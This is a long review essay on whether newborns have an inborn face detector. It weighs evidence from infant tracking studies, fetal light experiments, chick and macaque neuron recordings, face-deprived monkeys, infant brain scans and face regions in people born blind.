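Mark Johnson, Suzanne Dziurawiec and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline* (1991). According to Morton and Johnson, the 24 babies were 37 minutes old on average. Each baby lay on its back in the experimenter's lap, with a large protractor around its head. The experimenter held a white, head-shaped board over the baby's face, waited for the baby to look at it, then moved it slowly to one side. She had shuffled the boards and could see only their identical backs, so she didn't know which one she was holding. Two observers who did not know the purpose of the study later measured from video how far the babies had turned. On average, the babies' eyes followed the face through 48 degrees, a scrambled face through 40 and a blank board through 21.

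Putting features on the board in the wrong places added 19 degrees, and moving them to the right places added another 8. The preference for a face was statistically reliable, but most of the babies' extra interest came from having any features to look at.

Other attempts to replicate the finding have had mixed results. In 1983, Maurer and Young found that newborns' eyes followed a face further than a severely scrambled one, but not further than a moderately scrambled one, and that head turns did not differ. Easterbrook and colleagues (1999), in *Faceness or complexity*, showed 33 babies under two days old the same features in different arrangements. Turati and colleagues (2002) list this work as a failure to replicate, though they think most of the literature supports the original finding.

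Whether one-month-olds seem to prefer faces depends partly on the test. When Johnson's team showed babies still pictures, five-week-olds looked equally long at faces and non-faces, while ten-week-olds looked longest at the face. At 19 weeks, 12 of 15 babies looked at the face less than at any other pattern, perhaps because it had become too familiar to be interesting. The team then tested older babies in a slowly rotating chair. This resembled the newborns' test because the babies had to keep turning to hold a pattern in view. Here the preference for faces declined during the second month, just as the preference in the looking test was appearing. This pattern is hard to explain with a single skill that improves with practice, and it is the main behavioural reason for thinking that two systems are involved.

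### Lights through the womb

If babies prefer face-like patterns before birth, then seeing faces after birth can't explain the preference. In 2017, Reid and colleagues shone three spots of light through the abdomens of women in the last third of pregnancy. The spots formed a triangle, with either two on top, like eyes above a mouth, or one on top. The team found with ultrasound that fetuses turned their heads more often toward the face-like triangle. Reynolds and Roth (2018), in *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy*, called the study highly exploratory and wanted other researchers to validate and replicate it before anyone drew strong conclusions.

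Ronga and colleagues reported a loose replication in 2025. They tracked the lens of the fetus's eye, which is clearly visible on ultrasound, at about 26, 31 and 37 weeks of pregnancy. Fetuses already favoured the face-like pattern at 26 weeks. At that age, the preference was stronger in fetuses whose thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, had grown more, but the researchers call this finding exploratory.

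Two lights above one make a pattern that is top-heavy as well as face-like, and neither study compared it with a top-heavy pattern that did not resemble a face. Three members of the 2025 team acknowledge this limitation in the International Congress of Infant Studies' *At First Sight*. A mother's tissues also scatter light, so it is unclear how distinct the three spots were when they reached the fetus. These results suggest that some visual preference exists before birth, but they provide little evidence about what the preference is for.

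### What might newborns be responding to?

CONSPEC, the mechanism that Morton and Johnson proposed, contains a rough template of a face. Its rivals explain the same behaviour without one.

The simplest alternative to a face detector is that babies look at whatever their blurry eyes see best. Any picture can be described as a combination of light and dark stripes of different widths and orientations. Its amplitude spectrum records how strong each set of stripes is, and its phase spectrum records where the stripes lie. Morton, Johnson and Maurer (1990) discuss the linear systems model, in which only the amplitude spectrum affects what newborns prefer. Turning a picture upside down leaves its amplitude spectrum unchanged, so if the model were right, babies would be indifferent between a pattern and its inverted version. They aren't, even with simple geometric patterns. In 1996, Valenza and colleagues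 also found that newborns preferred a schematic face to a pattern designed to be as visible as possible to them, according to a summary in *The Evolution of Social Orienting* (Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues, 2011). Visibility clearly affects where babies look, but it can't fully explain their preferences.

A more serious alternative explanation is a general preference for top-heavy patterns. Simion and Di Giorgio (2015) review the evidence, much of it from their own laboratory, in *Face perception and processing in early infancy*. Newborns look longer at a shape with more elements in its upper half than at the same shape upside down, whether or not it resembles a face. They also prefer patterns with more elements at the wider end of the outline. A face has both properties because its two eyes sit in the upper, wider part.

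Two of these experiments are especially hard to reconcile with a face template. In one, newborns preferred three blobs scattered in the upper part of a head shape to three blobs arranged like a face. In the other, they preferred a photograph of a face with its features scrambled and placed mostly in the upper half to one of a normal face. A baby with a face template should have preferred the face both times. Simion and Di Giorgio suggest that newborns may simply see better in the upper part of their visual field.

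However, a preference for top-heavy patterns doesn't explain why contrast matters. In 2005, Farroni and colleagues found that newborns preferred upright faces when the features were dark on a light background, but not when the experimenters reversed light and dark, even though the reversed pattern is just as top-heavy. We would expect this result from a detector for faces lit from above, as they usually are outdoors, because the eyes and mouth then appear as dark patches. Simion and Di Giorgio reply that failing to find a preference doesn't prove that none exists, and that reversing the contrast might make the features harder to pick out. They want to see whether the same reversal also disrupts preferences between patterns unrelated to faces, which would be a fair test.

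A third possibility is that newborns' preference for faces comes from having two eyes. A team built a robot with two cameras and measured how closely the two images matched as it viewed different patterns. Because the eyes in a face are about as far apart as the baby's own, a face can produce an unusually good match, and the robot favoured face-like patterns without any template. Reynolds and Roth consider this the strongest available model of newborn preferences. But it doesn't reproduce newborns' preference for upright faces over inverted ones, so it would need an addition, such as a bias toward the upper part of the view.

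Newborns may be looking for eyes rather than whole faces. They look longer at faces with open eyes than at faces with closed ones, and longer at faces that look straight at them. But when Di Giorgio and colleagues showed newborns two copies of a monkey's face, one with its own eyes and one with human eyes, whose dark irises stand out against the white, the babies showed no preference. They also didn't prefer a human face to a monkey's when the two matched in contrast and similar properties. So newborns' interest in faces doesn't seem to depend on human eyes. They may still respond to any pair of dark spots, which in practice would be hard to distinguish from having a rough face template.

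The last alternative explanation is that newborns learn to prefer faces. Babies prefer their mother's face within two days of birth, and in one study that Reynolds and Roth describe, an average of four hours with her was enough. In another, newborns showed this preference only if they had heard their mother's voice since birth, which suggests that they had used the familiar voice to learn the face.

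In *What can face preference in newborns tell us about their face representation?*, Damon, Laboissière and colleagues (2026) found new evidence for learning. They tested White babies in France who were two to five days old and had presumably seen many more adults than other babies. When 21 of them saw an adult's face beside a newborn's, both White, they preferred the adult's by 0.95 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of research. Another 22 babies who saw Chinese faces showed no such preference, nor did 23 who saw the White faces upside down. An inborn liking for some feature of adult faces, such as their proportions, should have applied to the Chinese faces too. Damon and colleagues conclude that the babies preferred what was familiar.

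The conclusion is plausible, but it rests on two groups in which the study found no preference. With 22 babies, a study of this kind will often miss a preference smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations, so the babies may have had a preference for the Chinese adults that went undetected. The study also doesn't address how newborns tell faces from other things, since every picture showed a face. A baby could be born with a template that any face matches and then learn, within days, which faces are familiar.

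Learning is least convincing as an explanation for how the youngest babies respond. A baby who is nine or even 37 minutes old has had very little time to learn what a face looks like, and a line drawing on a board doesn't look much like her mother. But there were people in the room, so she could have learned something about faces in that time.

The explanations are also compatible with one another. A baby might be born with a general preference for top-heavy patterns, sharpened by some sensitivity to dark patches, and within hours begin to add what she has learned. By three months, babies prefer a real face even to a top-heavy scrambled one, so their preference has changed. Simion and Di Giorgio think top-heaviness and fit with the outline would be enough to draw a newborn's attention to faces often. Newborns would then have a useful salience signal, but it might not have evolved for faces.

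### Chicks that have never seen a face

Chicks can be tested before they have ever seen a face, which rules out learning from faces. Rosa Salva and colleagues gave such newly hatched chicks and newborn babies a choice between a photograph of a human face and an image of structured noise, matched to the face in colour and in the strength of its coarse and fine detail. The chicks approached the face and stayed near it, while the babies turned toward it first and looked at it longer. Human faces can be used to test chicks because chicks' early preferences are not specific to their own species.

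Chicks also pass a test on which babies did poorly. In a 2010 study by some of the same researchers, newly hatched chicks approached a face-like pattern more than other patterns, regardless of how many features lay in the upper half. They preferred it even to an equally top-heavy line of blobs. So top-heaviness explains the preferences of human newborns fairly well, but not those of chicks. Either the two species have different mechanisms, or the experiments with babies have missed something.

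In *Innate face-selectivity in the brain of young domestic chicks*, Kobylkov, Rosa-Salva and colleagues (2024) looked for the cells behind such a preference. They hatched six chicks in the dark and housed each alone in a cage with non-reflective walls, so it couldn't see even its own face. Everyone who fed or handled the chicks wore a black mask. The chicks learned to watch a screen on which an empty outline of a head appeared, sometimes followed by a mealworm.

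When the chicks were 8 to 12 days old, the researchers recorded from single cells in a high-level region of the bird brain that helps sort objects into categories. The chicks saw patterns of dots inside the head outline, each for half a second. One pattern had two dots above a third, like eyes and a beak. Others had the three dots upside down or in a line, or had only some of the features. Of 540 cells, 43 (8 percent) responded differently to the face-like pattern than to every other pattern. By shuffling the data, the researchers estimated that chance alone would produce about 20 such cells.

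That is roughly twice the chance level, but by the same standard, 39 cells singled out the beak, 33 the upside-down face and 33 the line. A difference between 43 and 33 could easily be luck, so the number of face cells doesn't by itself show that the chick's brain treats faces specially. However, the researchers found stronger statistical evidence for individual face cells than for the false positives in the shuffled data. They did not find this for the cells that preferred other patterns.

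The cells' combined activity is stronger evidence. The researchers trained a program to work out from the recordings which of 11 patterns a chick was seeing. Using only the face-selective cells, it identified the face 42 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for guessing. This figure is inflated because the researchers had chosen those cells for responding differently to the face, but the program still scored 24 percent when it used all the cells. The face-selective cells also responded less strongly to faces with the eyes shifted to one side, which the researchers had not used to select the cells.

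Some neuroscientists think that the young visual system responds only to simple properties such as shape and level of detail, and that responses to faces develop from these through experience. Kobylkov and colleagues answer that their upright, inverted and linear patterns had almost the same brightness and detail, so a cell could distinguish them only by the arrangement of the dots. This seems right for chicks, but it does not show that the same is true of monkeys or people.

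The recordings also don't show where the chick's brain first detects a face. About a third of the face-selective cells began their longest distinctive response only after the picture had disappeared, far too late to trigger a head-turning reflex. Kobylkov and colleagues think these cells may help with later processing, such as attention or decisions. The region gets much of its visual information through the bird's counterpart of the superior colliculus, so a detector there could be the source of the face signal, but nobody recorded from it.

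Chicks also hatch with visual preferences that have no obvious connection with faces. In *Predisposed and learned preferences for multipoint visual statistics*, Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues (2026) let chicks hatched in darkness choose between a partly regular texture and random black and white pixels (529 chicks were analysed across all experiments). Newly hatched chicks distinguished brighter or darker textures, horizontal lines and blocky rectangles from the random pixels, but showed no preference for or against small L-shaped corners. Adult humans and rats also find the corners hardest to distinguish. The corner pattern varies least from place to place in photographs of natural scenes, so it carries the least information. Zanon and colleagues infer that evolution has shaped the visual system so that it is tuned to the most informative regularities before any experience.

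The result is a little less clear than that because, at first, female chicks preferred the horizontal lines while males preferred the random pixels, and nobody knows why. The researchers therefore scored the strength of each group's preference, regardless of its direction. A group's average score can't fall below zero, so chance differences can look like weak preferences.

Even so, the study makes it more believable that an inexperienced animal could have general preferences for informative patterns. But these particular preferences can't explain why chicks prefer an upright face to an inverted one, because turning a pattern upside down doesn't change its brightness, lines or rectangles.

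### Where would a primate's detector be?

The usual candidate for an inborn face detector is the superior colliculus, in the midbrain. It receives some signals straight from the retina, so it could respond to faces and turn the eyes toward them before the visual cortex has matured. Some behavioural evidence fits this idea. Newborns have shown a preference for face-like patterns only when the patterns appear toward the outer side of an eye's view, and signals from that side feed more strongly into the midbrain route.

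Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues (2014), in *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus*, recorded from 605 cells in the upper layers of the colliculus while monkeys performed a matching task. The pictures included photographs of faces, line drawings, geometric shapes and three dark blobs on a bright oval, and 216 of the cells responded to them. These cells responded soonest to the blobs. Their combined activity distinguished the blobs from the other pictures within the first 25 milliseconds and sorted the rest over the next 75. Removing the fine detail from the pictures made no difference. These results are close to what a crude, fast face detector would produce.

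But the cells might have been responding to eyes or mouths, however they were arranged. Le, Le and colleagues (2020) tested this in *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection Is Embedded in the Monkey Superior Colliculus*, using drawings that contained the same features in a face-like or a random arrangement. The 146 cells they recorded in two adult monkeys responded, on average, faster and more strongly to the face-like drawings. As a group, the 32 cells that covered the centre of the view could begin to distinguish the face-like drawings from the random ones within 50 milliseconds.

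The match with newborns is imperfect, however. The monkeys' cells responded about as strongly to an upside-down face as to an upright one, and still favoured faces when light and dark were reversed, whereas newborns' preference for faces depends on both orientation and contrast. The monkeys had also practised telling these drawings apart for juice until they were right 96 percent of the time, so some of the cells' selectivity could have come from training.

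Yu, Katz and colleagues used a broader set of pictures in *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus* (2023; published in *Neuron* in 2024). They recorded from 222 cells while showing two adult macaques 150 photographs of faces, bodies, hands, fruit and vegetables, and manufactured objects. The five groups were matched in contrast, size and amount of coarse and fine detail, so the cells could not pick out faces by a difference in contrast, for example. Most of the cells covered an area well away from the centre of the monkey's view, where a detector would be useful for turning the eyes towards a face.

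Cells in the monkey's colliculus began responding more to faces within 50 milliseconds of a picture appearing. By 60 milliseconds, about half the cells responded differently to different kinds of picture, and nearly all of these responded most to faces. A computer program could then tell from the cells' activity whether the monkey was seeing a face or something else with 80 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Face patches, the regions of visual cortex whose cells respond more to faces than to other things, typically take 80 to 100 milliseconds to show a preference, so the colliculus's early response to faces can't depend on signals from them.

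The colliculus might still depend on an earlier part of the cortex to respond to faces. Visual signals can reach the colliculus directly from the retina, or they can go through a relay in the thalamus to the primary visual cortex and then down to the colliculus. Yu and colleagues temporarily silenced the relay with a drug and left the direct route intact. Cells in the colliculus then almost stopped responding to faces, hands and objects, which suggests that the direct route is not enough on its own. The cells were still active when there was nothing to see, so the drug had not simply shut them down. The monkeys also failed to look toward 90 percent of targets in the affected part of their view, up from 13 percent before the injection.

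In an adult macaque, then, the fast response seems to depend on the cortex but not on the face patches. Yu and colleagues used a simple computer model to simulate cells in the primary visual cortex, which respond to edges at particular places and angles. They found that a weighted sum of the cells' signals could separate faces from other pictures with about 80 percent accuracy. A model of the signals leaving the relay was much less accurate. The colliculus might therefore detect faces by combining edges that the cortex has already found.

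The silencing experiment doesn't prove that the cortex supplies the preference for faces, because the cells lost their responses to everything, not just faces. The direct route may carry some information about faces but need extra input from the cortex to make the cells fire. Even so, it would be a poor face detector on its own, at least in adults.

The colliculus is tuned to more than faces. Bogadhi and Hafed found that its cells respond more to objects in general than to visual noise, which *Saccadic “inhibition” unveils the late influence of image content on oculomotor programming* interprets as a possible sign of a general object detector. Yu, Katz and Krauzlis (2026), in *Neuronal processing of facial expressions in the primate superior colliculus*, have since found one group of cells with a fast preference for threatening expressions and another with a slower preference for fearful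 ones, a difference that three blobs could hardly convey.

### Why adult monkeys can't settle the question

None of these recordings shows whether a monkey is born with a face detector. By adulthood, a macaque has seen faces many thousands of times. Its primary visual cortex has developed with visual experience, and the connections from that cortex to the colliculus may have changed too. If faces had been worth looking at quickly, those connections could have come to favour the edges that faces contain. The adult colliculus would then respond to faces within 50 milliseconds even if the newborn's did not respond to them.

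A newborn's colliculus might depend on the direct route from the retina and come to depend on the cortex only later. If so, we would learn little about how a newborn finds a face by silencing the relay in an adult. Yu and colleagues say only that their circuit could explain newborns' behaviour if it had similar properties at birth. Krauzlis, the senior researcher, goes somewhat further in the National Eye Institute's *NIH researchers discover a new face-detecting brain circuit* (2024), saying the team believes the circuit may drive the development of more advanced face recognition.

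The newborn's cortex may also be more active than the original theory assumed. In babies one to five days old, part of the temporal cortex responds more to moving faces than to moving arms or objects, and the response is stronger in babies who have been alive for more hours. Within days of birth, electrical recordings from the scalp also show a stronger response to upright face-like patterns than to inverted ones. Some of this may be fast learning, but the cortex could still be contributing to the newborn's preference for faces.

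The most direct test would be to record from the superior colliculus of very young monkeys that had never seen a face, first with the relay to the cortex working and then with it silenced. Researchers have raised monkeys without letting them see faces, but the long deprivation may itself alter the brain. Chicks largely avoid this problem because they can see and walk within a day or so of hatching. Kobylkov and colleagues say that only recordings from below the cortex, in young animals with no experience of faces, could give direct evidence of an inborn detector there.

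## Does early looking make the cortex specialise in faces?

A preference for looking at faces can explain how the cortex comes to specialise in them only if looking changes what the cortex learns. The hypothesis is that a detector makes an infant look at faces more than she otherwise would, and that this extra exposure makes a patch of her cortex selective for faces. A patch is selective if it responds more to faces than to any other kind of picture. Responding more to faces than to landscapes isn't enough, because the patch might be responding to anything round.

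If early looking makes the cortex specialise in faces, infants should look at faces before their cortex becomes selective for them, and the selectivity should grow with experience. An animal that never sees a face should develop normal patches for the things it does see, but no face patches. Its detector should still turn its eyes toward the first face it meets, unless the detector has stopped working by then. Disabling the detector at birth should delay or weaken the face patches.

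Deprivation is a good test of the second link but a poor test of the first. Even if infants learned to look at faces without a detector, we would still expect an animal that never saw a face to lack face patches.

### Monkeys that grew up without faces

Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, compared three macaques that had never seen a real face with four that had grown up among other monkeys. Laboratory staff hand-reared the three, always wearing welders' masks around them. The staff played with them several times a day and gave them toys and furry surrogate mothers that moved when the monkeys did. A curtain separated the three monkeys from others in the room, which they could hear and smell. They saw no faces until they were at least 90 days old, and then only in test pictures. The tests took up at most two hours a week. The three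 stayed lively and curious, and later settled into ordinary social groups.

While the monkeys looked at pictures of faces, hands and objects, the researchers scanned their brains with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. By 200 days of age, ordinary macaques have four or five face patches along the superior temporal sulcus, a long groove on the side of the brain. The face-deprived monkeys first saw faces in the scanner at 151 to 225 days, and their responses were weak, inconsistent or absent. They still had no face patches at 400 days, the oldest age tested (Powell, Kosakowski and Saxe, 2018, *Social Origins of Cortical Face Areas*).

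The usual face region in these monkeys responded to faces, but less than to hands or objects. The researchers also checked whether any preference for faces appeared in the same places from one scan to the next. After they excluded the spots that preferred objects, the maps from different scans had an average correlation of 0.72 in the ordinary monkeys and 0.02 in the deprived ones.

The rest of the deprived monkeys' visual cortex looked normal, with patches for hands, bodies and scenes in roughly the usual places and a normal map of the visual field. Their hand patches were, if anything, larger than usual, at about 311 cubic millimetres compared with 202. General damage therefore does not explain the missing face patches. Only three monkeys were deprived, but all three lacked face patches, and the study is strong evidence that a macaque must see faces to form face patches, or at least to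 keep them.

It also helps to explain why face patches appear in the same places in every monkey. A macaque's visual cortex already contains a map of the visual field at birth, with some regions representing the centre of gaze and others the edges. Monkeys look straight at faces, whereas scenes extend to the edges of their view. Arcaro and colleagues found most face patches in the regions for the centre and scene patches in the regions for the edges. They suggest that a monkey's looking habits determine which part of the map is most exposed to each category. In earlier work from the same laboratory, young monkeys that trained intensively on symbols developed patches for them, even though monkeys are very unlikely to have evolved a region specifically for symbols.

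### Do monkeys have to learn to look at faces?

Arcaro and colleagues also tracked where the monkeys looked while viewing pictures for three seconds each. Nineteen of the pictures clearly showed both faces and hands. All four ordinary monkeys looked more at the faces, and all three deprived monkeys looked more at the hands. In pictures with neither, the two groups looked at much the same things, mostly edges and small dark areas. The researchers concluded that looking at faces is not innate. They thought the ordinary monkeys had learned that faces were worth looking at, and the deprived monkeys had learned the same about hands.

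The ordinary monkeys became interested in faces well before they developed face patches, as the causal claim predicts. But the deprived monkeys were tested too late to show whether they had been born with a detector. Powell and colleagues equate 450 days of a macaque's life with five years of a human's, which would make a 90-day-old macaque about as mature as a one-year-old child. Human newborns tend to follow face-like patterns, but this tendency declines in the second month. A detector in the deprived monkeys might therefore have worked for a few weeks, while they saw no faces, and faded long before the test. By 90 days, the monkeys had also had time to become interested in hands, which could easily have hidden a weak preference for faces.

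Arcaro and colleagues considered a version of this objection, that monkeys are born with a tendency to look at faces but need to see faces to keep it. They answered that such a tendency would be weak and hard to distinguish from learning. That is true at 90 days, but the two ideas lead to different predictions for the first week. Testing these would take only a few minutes of showing face-like patterns to deprived monkeys soon after birth, though it would make the deprivation slightly less complete. The idea of a fading detector was not invented to explain this experiment's results, since Morton and Johnson had proposed in 1991 that the early preference gives way to control by the cortex.

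An older deprivation study by Sugita, which other researchers had cited as evidence that monkeys are born with an interest in faces, is also inconclusive. Arcaro and colleagues noted that Sugita's deprived monkeys looked at faces more than at objects on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because the group was small, this result is weak evidence for either side.

Similarly, the face patches might be missing because monkeys are born with them and lose them without use. However, nobody has found patches at birth that respond selectively to a category such as faces. In one-month-old macaques with normal experience, the regions that later become face patches respond more to faces than to scenes, but no more to faces than to objects. A preference for rounded things at the centre of gaze would produce the same result.

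Three of the researchers, Livingstone, Arcaro and Schade, later narrowed the disagreement in *Cortex Is Cortex*. They accept that their theory of how patches form doesn't explain why newborns look at faces, and they support Johnson's two-system model, but they "reject the idea of an actual face template". They suggest that early looking reflects, at least in part, the bias toward top-heavy patterns, which may have evolved because what happens above the horizon often matters for survival. The superior colliculus could produce this bias because it responds more strongly to the upper part of the view. They also argue that the contrast between eyes and skin varies too much among people and among primate species for a fixed template to be a good guide.

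Both sides can therefore agree that something unlearned leads infants to look at faces, and that looking at faces helps to build face patches. They still disagree about how specific the unlearned part is. A general learner may not need it to be very specific, because human and macaque mothers often hold their infants face to face, and in that position a preference for anything dark and high up will usually lead the infant to look at a face.

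### Face regions in the first months

If the cortex learns about faces by looking, it might need years of practice. Saxe and Kosakowski (2025) describe a theory of this kind, in which a subcortical mechanism directs a baby's eyes and the cortex slowly learns from what she sees. On this theory, regions near the back of the brain, which receive visual signals first, should become selective for faces early, and regions at the front, which deal with what a face means, should follow much later.

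They compare this theory with evidence from three regions that respond to faces in adults. The fusiform face area, on the underside of the brain, responds to almost any face, even a black-and-white silhouette. A region in the superior temporal sulcus responds most to moving faces and also to voices. Part of the medial prefrontal cortex, where the two frontal lobes meet, responds to people who matter to the viewer, such as a friend or someone looking straight at her.

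Early studies fitted the slow theory fairly well. Researchers found responses selective for faces in the fusiform face area of five-year-olds, and the area kept growing through adolescence. In a small fMRI study of babies aged four to six months, the regions that later specialise in faces responded more to faces than to scenes, but as much to toys as to faces. Macaques showed the same pattern until about 200 days old.

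A larger study of babies gave a different result. In *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy*, Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues (2024) scanned awake infants while they watched videos of children's faces, children's hands and feet, moving toys, and landscapes. Babies move a lot, so the researchers discarded much of the data, and their main analysis used 37 sessions from 33 babies. They used part of each session's data to find the places that responded most to faces, then measured how those places responded in the rest. This method is sound because a chance response in the first part is unlikely to recur in the second.

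All three regions responded more to faces than to the other videos, even in the younger half of the sample, aged two to five months. The evidence was weakest for the medial prefrontal cortex, which responded more to faces than to toys in the younger babies, but not significantly by the usual standard. Results from maps averaged across babies were also not significant after correction for the many places tested, though the images were distorted and hard to align between babies.

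Saxe and Kosakowski conclude that the three regions develop in parallel. Selectivity did not increase significantly with age in any of them, and no region clearly lagged behind the others. But selectivity trended upward in all three, and a study of this size could easily miss gradual growth or a short delay between regions. The evidence that selectivity begins early is therefore stronger than the evidence that it begins at the same time in all three regions.

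A fourth region, the occipital face area, is evidence against a strict progression from back to front. It lies behind the fusiform face area and seems to process parts of faces. In the younger babies it responded more to faces than to landscapes, but not reliably more than to toys or bodies. In the older babies it was selective for faces. It may therefore have matured later than a region further along the visual pathway.

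Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which measures blood oxygen by shining light through the skull, supports the early dates for the superior temporal sulcus and the medial prefrontal cortex, but it can't reach the fusiform face area. In one study of four-month-olds, both regions responded more when a face turned to look at the baby than when it turned away. In another, of babies aged four to nine months, the superior temporal sulcus responded more to baby talk than to adult speech, whoever was speaking, while the medial prefrontal cortex responded more when the speaker was the baby's mother.

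These results count against slow learning, but fast learning could still explain them. Even a two-month-old has spent much of her waking life in someone's arms, and the cortex's response to moving faces is stronger in newborns who have been alive for more hours. If a detector makes a baby see faces more often, selective regions should appear sooner, so early selectivity might even be a sign of a detector.

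The human and monkey dates are still hard to reconcile. If one macaque day equals four human days, 200 macaque days correspond to more than two human years, yet Kosakowski and colleagues found selective regions in babies of two to five months. One possible reason is that the babies watched moving faces, while all but the youngest macaques saw still photographs. Another is that the two species differ.

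### Trees and rubber ducks

Two-month-olds also distinguish things that nobody would propose an inborn detector for. O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, scanned 130 babies at around two months and got usable data from 101. The babies saw three pictures from each of 12 categories: cats, birds, crabs, squirrels, rubber ducks, trees, food, dishes, towels, fences, shopping carts and supermarket shelves. The researchers left out faces because people may have special machinery for them.

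They then compared the activity patterns the pictures produced. In the ventral visual cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that includes the fusiform face area, two pictures of cats produced more similar patterns than a picture of a cat and one of a towel. Similarities in size, colour, elongation and compactness didn't account for this. The patterns also separated animate from inanimate things, and their correlation with that division was 0.20 at two months, 0.55 in the babies scanned at nine months and 0.66 in adults. At every age, the patterns grouped rubber ducks with the animals.

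Special detectors can't explain these categories unless there is one for shopping carts. A more general mechanism must let the young cortex sort what it sees, and that mechanism could presumably sort faces too. The cortex might therefore learn to tell faces from other things without a detector, so its ability to do this at two months is not evidence that one exists. A detector could still explain why babies look at faces so much and why faces end up with their own cortical regions. O'Doherty and colleagues looked for information spread across a large area, which can distinguish trees from towels without any part of it specialising in trees.

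The rubber duck could be a partial exception. It has eyes and a bill, so a crude face detector might respond to it, and the detector's signals might help the cortex group it with animals. But its bird shape alone would be enough to explain the result.

It is unclear how much of this sorting babies learn. Their brain activity patterns matched those of an artificial neural network better after the network had been trained on pictures than before, even when it had learned without labels. This shows that visual experience can produce features like those babies have, but not that it did so in babies. Two-month-olds see poorly, and most have probably seen few examples of some categories, such as crabs. O'Doherty and colleagues suspect that the ventral cortex may start out partly prepared to distinguish categories in general, which would make the details quicker to learn.

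Telling cats from towels is also far from understanding what either is. In The Transmitter's *Infant visual system categorizes common objects by 2 months of age*, O'Doherty leaves open whether babies who can tell a cat from other things have any idea what a cat is.

### Faces as company

Babies may also look at faces because faces respond to them. Powell and colleagues accept that a template may drive looking at birth, but think that within weeks babies choose to look at faces because they enjoy the exchange. If an adult who has been smiling and talking suddenly holds still, a baby looks away and seems less happy. Babies also lose interest when researchers replace a live partner with a recording of the same person. A detector for three dark blobs would respond in much the same way before and after either change.

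Powell and colleagues suggest that the medial prefrontal cortex registers the value of these exchanges. It might shape the face regions indirectly, through looking, because reward keeps the baby's eyes on people who respond to her. It might also act directly, through inborn connections to the fusiform face area and the superior temporal sulcus. A face that appeared while someone was stroking or talking to the baby would then produce a stronger response in those regions, which might help them specialise.

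The direct version predicts that a baby monkey that saw plenty of faces, but only as still photographs paired with juice, should develop abnormal face regions. It also predicts that if the monkey's companions had some other responsive display instead of faces, such as a pattern of lights, the face regions might specialise in that display.

Some later evidence fits the broader proposal. Powell and colleagues predicted that the medial prefrontal cortex would respond to social exchanges about as early as any part of the cortex responds to faces, and the scans of two- to five-month-olds suggest that it does. They also expected its response to a person to predict how much a baby later looked at that person. In a 2020 study that Saxe and Kosakowski describe, babies whose medial prefrontal cortex responded more strongly to a smiling face later showed a stronger preference for that person. But this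 is only a correlation, and it does little to explain how the face regions form.

Livingstone and colleagues think the indirect route is enough. On their account, social life rewards babies for looking at faces, and this looking makes the cortex specialise in them. They point out that in monkeys, the face patches have weaker connections to the medial prefrontal cortex than the surrounding cortex does, which counts against the direct route.

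The face-deprived monkeys saw hands, rather than faces, during feeding and play, so the social value of hands might have led them to take over the face region. Powell and colleagues say this didn't happen, because the strongest responses to hands were elsewhere. Livingstone and colleagues reply that the usual face region had come to respond more to hands than to any other category, although responses to hands were stronger deeper in the groove, as they are in ordinary monkeys. They wouldn't have expected a large shift anyway, since both groups of monkeys had seen hands all their lives. Pictures of the welders' masks might make a better test, because the face-deprived monkeys saw the masks where a face would be, during the same feeding and play, and ordinary monkeys had no such history with them.

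### Face regions in people born blind

In 2020, Ratan Murty, Kanwisher and colleagues tested 15 people who had been blind since birth, according to MIT News' *Face-specific brain area responds to faces even in people born blind*. Each person lay in a scanner and felt 3D-printed faces, hands, chairs and mazes on a rotating ring. The faces produced a specific response where the face region usually lies, on the underside of the brain, and it was about as strong as when sighted people felt the same objects. The simplest version of the looking theory predicts that people born blind should have no face region, because they have never looked at a face.

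The region's connections were a better guide to why the response appears there than visual input from the centre of gaze or a preference for curved shapes. The researchers trained a computer model to predict the location of the face response from how activity in each place rose and fell with activity elsewhere in the brain. A model trained on sighted people worked for blind people, and vice versa. Connections to the frontal and parietal lobes seemed to matter most. Input from the centre of gaze can't explain the location in someone who has never had any. The region also didn't respond more to spheres and eggs than to cubes, as it might if it preferred curved shapes.

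Other studies have found similar responses to sounds. *Development of visual category selectivity in ventral visual cortex* (2017) reports that sounds related to faces, bodies, scenes and objects produced distinct responses in the visual cortex of 14 people born blind. In *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind* (2023), Plaza, Renier and colleagues taught blind people to recognise simple drawings of faces that a device had converted into sound. These sounds also activated the left fusiform face area.

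These findings show that a face region can develop without looking at faces. But the adults studied had decades of experience with other people's voices and, to some extent, their faces. Livingstone and colleagues think responses of this kind show how far experience can reshape the cortex after birth. The region may also respond to more than faces. In *Visual experience contributes to separation of face and language responses*, 20 people born blind touched faces, read braille and listened to speech. In the left hemisphere, their responses to faces and language overlapped, whereas in sighted people, responses to faces and written words occupied separate areas. Perhaps this part of the cortex starts out suited to communication in general, and vision helps divide it into areas for faces and language.

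Sighted monkeys that had never seen a face lacked face patches, while people who had never seen anything had a face region. This may be because blind people get to know faces by touch and sound, and no visual objects compete for the same cortex, whereas hands and objects could compete for it in the deprived monkeys. The experimenters also tested the monkeys only with pictures. The monkeys had heard and smelled their neighbours for months, and the regions that normally become face patches might have responded to a monkey's call.

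### Silencing the superior colliculus

None of this shows whether a subcortical detector does anything for the cortex beyond turning the eyes. Yu, Katz and Krauzlis (2025) tested this directly in the conference report *Contributions of primate superior colliculus to face processing in temporal cortex*. They recorded from face-selective cells in one of the macaque's face patches while the animal viewed faces, bodies and manufactured objects, first with the superior colliculus working normally and then with it temporarily silenced.

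Silencing the colliculus made the cells less selective for faces, mainly when the pictures appeared in the part of the view that the silenced area covers. The effect occurred mostly between about 70 and 140 milliseconds after a picture appeared, during the cells' first response. The colliculus begins to prefer faces within 50 milliseconds, so its signals could arrive in time to contribute to that response. Cells selective for bodies also became less selective, though preliminary results suggest a weaker effect.

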